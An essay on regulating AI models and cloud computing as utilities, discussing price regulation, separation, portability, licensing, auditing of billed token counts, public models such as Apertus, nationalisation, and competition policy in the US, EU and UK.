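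New chips also make old prices uncompetitive. If a price were high enough for the owner of H100 chips to recover their cost, a newcomer with B200s, which produce tokens far more cheaply, could undercut it. Regulators can keep such a price in place only if they also keep newcomers out, which would deprive customers of the cheaper service.

To include training costs in the price, the regulator would also have to forecast sales, because the average cost of a token falls as more tokens are sold.

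A guaranteed return can also encourage waste. If investors need 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $1 billion of data centres earns them $20 million a year more than they need, whether or not customers benefit. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect.

A simple price cap would avoid some of these problems, because the company could keep whatever it saved by cutting costs. But AI prices have fallen so fast that a cap set two years ago would now be far above the market price, and would limit prices only if competition stopped.

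### Separation, portability and licensing

Separation would stop a company that hosts other businesses from competing with them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* lists it among the traditional utility tools that could apply to cloud companies. Separation would deal with conflicts of interest like the one at Microsoft, which gives new GPUs to its own applications and research before offering them to its cloud customers.

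High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that separating cloud hosting from the services built on it would solve no real problem. Separation would also lose some of the savings from designing chips, data centres and software together. A model developer would be hard to split in this way, because a product like ChatGPT joins an application to a model. If OpenAI had to choose between selling ChatGPT and selling access to its models, it might keep ChatGPT, leaving independent software makers with one fewer supplier.

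Interoperability rules would require different companies' systems to work together, and portability rules would let customers take their data when they leave. Much of the basic connection between software and models is already standard. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used one request format to test ten resellers of AI models, because all ten accepted OpenAI's format.

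A portability rule would therefore do more good if it covered what is still hard to move, such as an agent's record of its user's habits. Gahntz recommends interoperability and cheaper switching between cloud companies because they would help in most of his scenarios. A customer who moved everything would still have to test the new model, because it would respond differently to the same instructions. Records that are easy to move are also easier for a thief or a careless application to misuse.

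Licensing lets a regulator decide who may enter a market. It made some sense for electricity because a second set of wires down the same street was expensive. The case is weaker for models, since a second developer adds little to total costs in a large market. Safety might still justify licensing if licences kept dangerous models off the market. But applicants have to pay for tests and lawyers before they have any customers, which is easier for large companies. The withdrawal of Fable in June also showed that a government can control releases without publishing any criteria.

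### Token counts as a test of regulation

Regulating a price is of little use if the seller can change the quantity without the buyer noticing. An inspector can check an electricity meter by attaching another meter to the same wire. A customer of a hosted model gets both the text and the token count from the seller, and the count often includes hidden reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot read.

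Lin and colleagues held the same 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o five times through each of ten resellers and through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI charged the expected $2.27. Eight resellers charged what their published prices implied, one charged 7.6% more, and another charged 62.8% more ($11.09 instead of $6.81).

These expected bills used the resellers' own token counts. One reseller that passed the test reported about 365,000 tokens of output, compared with 201,000 at OpenAI, and charged $8.50. Its answers may really have been longer, but a regulator that checked only the arithmetic would not find out why the count was higher.

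Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* how a seller could lengthen answers on purpose. They tried five methods on four open-weight models, including a hidden instruction to explain things at greater length. Every method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. The token counts would still be correct, so checking them would not reveal the padding.

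One test checks whether a seller has pushed a model to write at length by asking the service 20 questions twice, adding a request for a longer answer the second time. An ordinary model then writes much more, but a model already pushed to write at length adds little. Of 15 tested services that resold OpenAI's models, seven showed little increase in length.

Chen and colleagues say this does not prove deliberate overcharging. All seven services were selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four selling the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. The researchers set the test's thresholds using smaller open-weight models, and newer models may respond differently to a request for more detail.

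Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three auditing methods and found that each relied on evidence a dishonest seller could manipulate. In the worst case, the seller could inflate the count of hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection, raising a $100 bill to about $1,569.

Letting the customer read the reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem, because software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that caught several kinds of false reporting after about 70 answers. Hoque and colleagues found that a seller who knew how such a test worked could still overstate the count by about 51%. These experiments show that a dishonest seller could overstate token counts, but they provide no evidence that the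 leading labs do so.

A trustworthy meter would need records that the seller cannot alter later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the customer signs a spending limit and each company that handles a request signs a receipt for it. An auditor then matches every request with one receipt and recalculates the bill. Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof shows that the seller ran the stated model on that request. With signed receipts alone, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, a delay few users would notice. The system works only if sellers take part, so a law might have to require them to.

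Even an accurate token count is a poor measure of work, because a token costs far more to produce for a single user than in a full batch. A fixed price per token cannot match both costs.

Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token-as-a-Utility* that no meter for individual requests can simultaneously match costs exactly, add up across requests and be unaffected by other customers' usage. They also cite research showing that the same text can need up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

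One proposal would charge separately for reserved capacity and for use, then adjust the bill for how full the batches were. In simulations, this cut the mispricing between customers from a factor of 7.4 with plain token counts to 1.06. Electricity companies' demand charges also separated capacity from use. Mobile operators in China already sell monthly token allowances like those for mobile data, and the Singaporean operator Singtel began selling AI by the token in October 2026.

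### Could regulation protect the incumbents?

Utility status can benefit the company it is meant to restrain. A traditional utility accepts limits on its prices and may get a protected territory and a predictable return in exchange. OpenAI, which is still losing money, might find this arrangement attractive. Regulation also did not stop AT&T, then a telephone monopoly, from shelving Hickman's answering machine in the 1930s.

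Sitaraman argues that utility law was often meant to help businesses, for example by giving companies that shipped goods fair terms from railways. He is replying to people who see all utility law as "regulatory capture" because businesses can benefit from it. This is a good answer to them, but it does not show that capture is rare.

The risk of capture depends heavily on which rules a government adopts. Rules on equal treatment and portability put duties on existing companies without preventing anyone from competing with them, whereas guaranteed returns and entry licences can protect those companies from competition. A government worried about capture could adopt the equal treatment and portability rules and leave prices to competition as long as there are several good models.

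### Public models and computing

A government can also offer an alternative to private AI. Sitaraman's *Public Options* compares the efforts of nine governments, some of which outsource the work to private companies while others provide a service themselves. India's minister for information technology has described shared computing as a public good (*Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*).

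In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a publicly developed model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights and, unlike most developers of open-weight models, documented the training data and methods, so other researchers can study how the model was made.

The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a little more than Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and about a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. A small, rich country can evidently pay for training on this scale. But Apertus was well behind the best models when it appeared, and Switzerland would have to keep paying for new versions for it to stay useful.

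A public model can help people who never use it, because a slightly worse model sold at cost holds down the price of a better one. If the public model fell too far behind, private developers could raise their prices again, and taxpayers would get little benefit from funding it.

Public hosting has its own risk because the government would receive people's requests. A state that could read a journalist's drafts or refuse to answer political questions might be more dangerous than a company that could do the same. Switzerland's approach reduces this risk because people can run the published model on their own machines or choose another host.

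Governments could buy computing capacity cheaply after an AI crash. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 proposal to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, though the government would soon have to replace the chips.

### Nationalisation

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Spencer Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and too dangerous to leave to a few oligarchs. Ackerman criticises a bill that Anthropic has drafted, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. He also points to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

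If the companies' own warnings are right, it is hard to justify letting their shareholders decide how much risk everyone else should take. Public ownership would also let citizens share in any rent the companies earned and vote out the government that controlled them, a power customers do not have over a company's board.

Nationalising an AI lab would give the government all the powers of a model's host. Officials could read users' requests and decide who received the best model. Nationalisation would move power from a private company to the state, and it would be safer only if courts and legislators could control how officials used the models.

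Public ownership of the AI labs would also be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and investors value OpenAI alone at more than $1 trillion. A government that bought Anthropic would take on its commitments to rent computers and would still depend on private cloud companies and Nvidia, and the researchers could leave. A crash in the labs' valuations would lower the price, but public ownership would also be less urgent if people needed the labs less than investors had hoped.

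### Competition law and what governments have done

Competition law can deal with a particular abuse without anyone deciding whether AI is a utility. It can stop a harmful merger or an exclusive contract and leave other companies alone. However, Ramzanali and Rajan complain that lawsuits are slow and lead to a different remedy for each company. Even a successful case may leave the company intact, as the rulings against Google did.

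Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass a neutrality law. They think the FTC could also write a rule under its existing powers, but expect companies to challenge it in court. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. It would have applied only to services that the FTC and the Justice Department had designated.

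In the United States, recent federal policy has focused more on replacing state AI laws than on limiting the owners' market power. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline, by setting up a group to bring lawsuits. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework.

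Ray, Whitbread and colleagues report in *The Federal Administration Makes Legislative Recommendations for U.S. AI Policy* that the administration has also sent Congress non-binding recommendations that rely mainly on existing law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that this reliance is the problem. They compare stretching old laws to cover new technology with making hasty repairs to software, which becomes harder to change with each one. They want Congress to create an expert agency. On 2 December 2026 they wrote that the country had never regulated the problems posed by the cloud, search and app-store markets that AI depends on.

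The European Union has gone further on cloud computing with its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025. The act requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act, which already bans some forms of self-preferencing. These measures would make it easier to leave a host, but they do not set prices for AI.

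The Commission has also been preparing a law on cloud and AI development. The campaign group OMI wants the law to treat the cloud as a form of public utility. After a Commission workshop in June 2025, OMI had the impression that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe already had. Without that figure, a government cannot tell whether public data centres would fill a shortage or duplicate idle machines.

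In the United Kingdom, a 2024 law allows the Competition and Markets Authority to set rules for individual companies that have "strategic market status" in a digital market. The regulator can therefore act without first proving that a company broke competition law. Holmgren suggests in *New British Antitrust Legislation Provide Model for U.S. Tech Regulation* that the United States could use a similar approach for cloud companies.

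In July 2025 an inquiry into cloud computing by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status. In October 2025 the authority gave Google that status in search. The decision covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant, so the two are subject to different rules.
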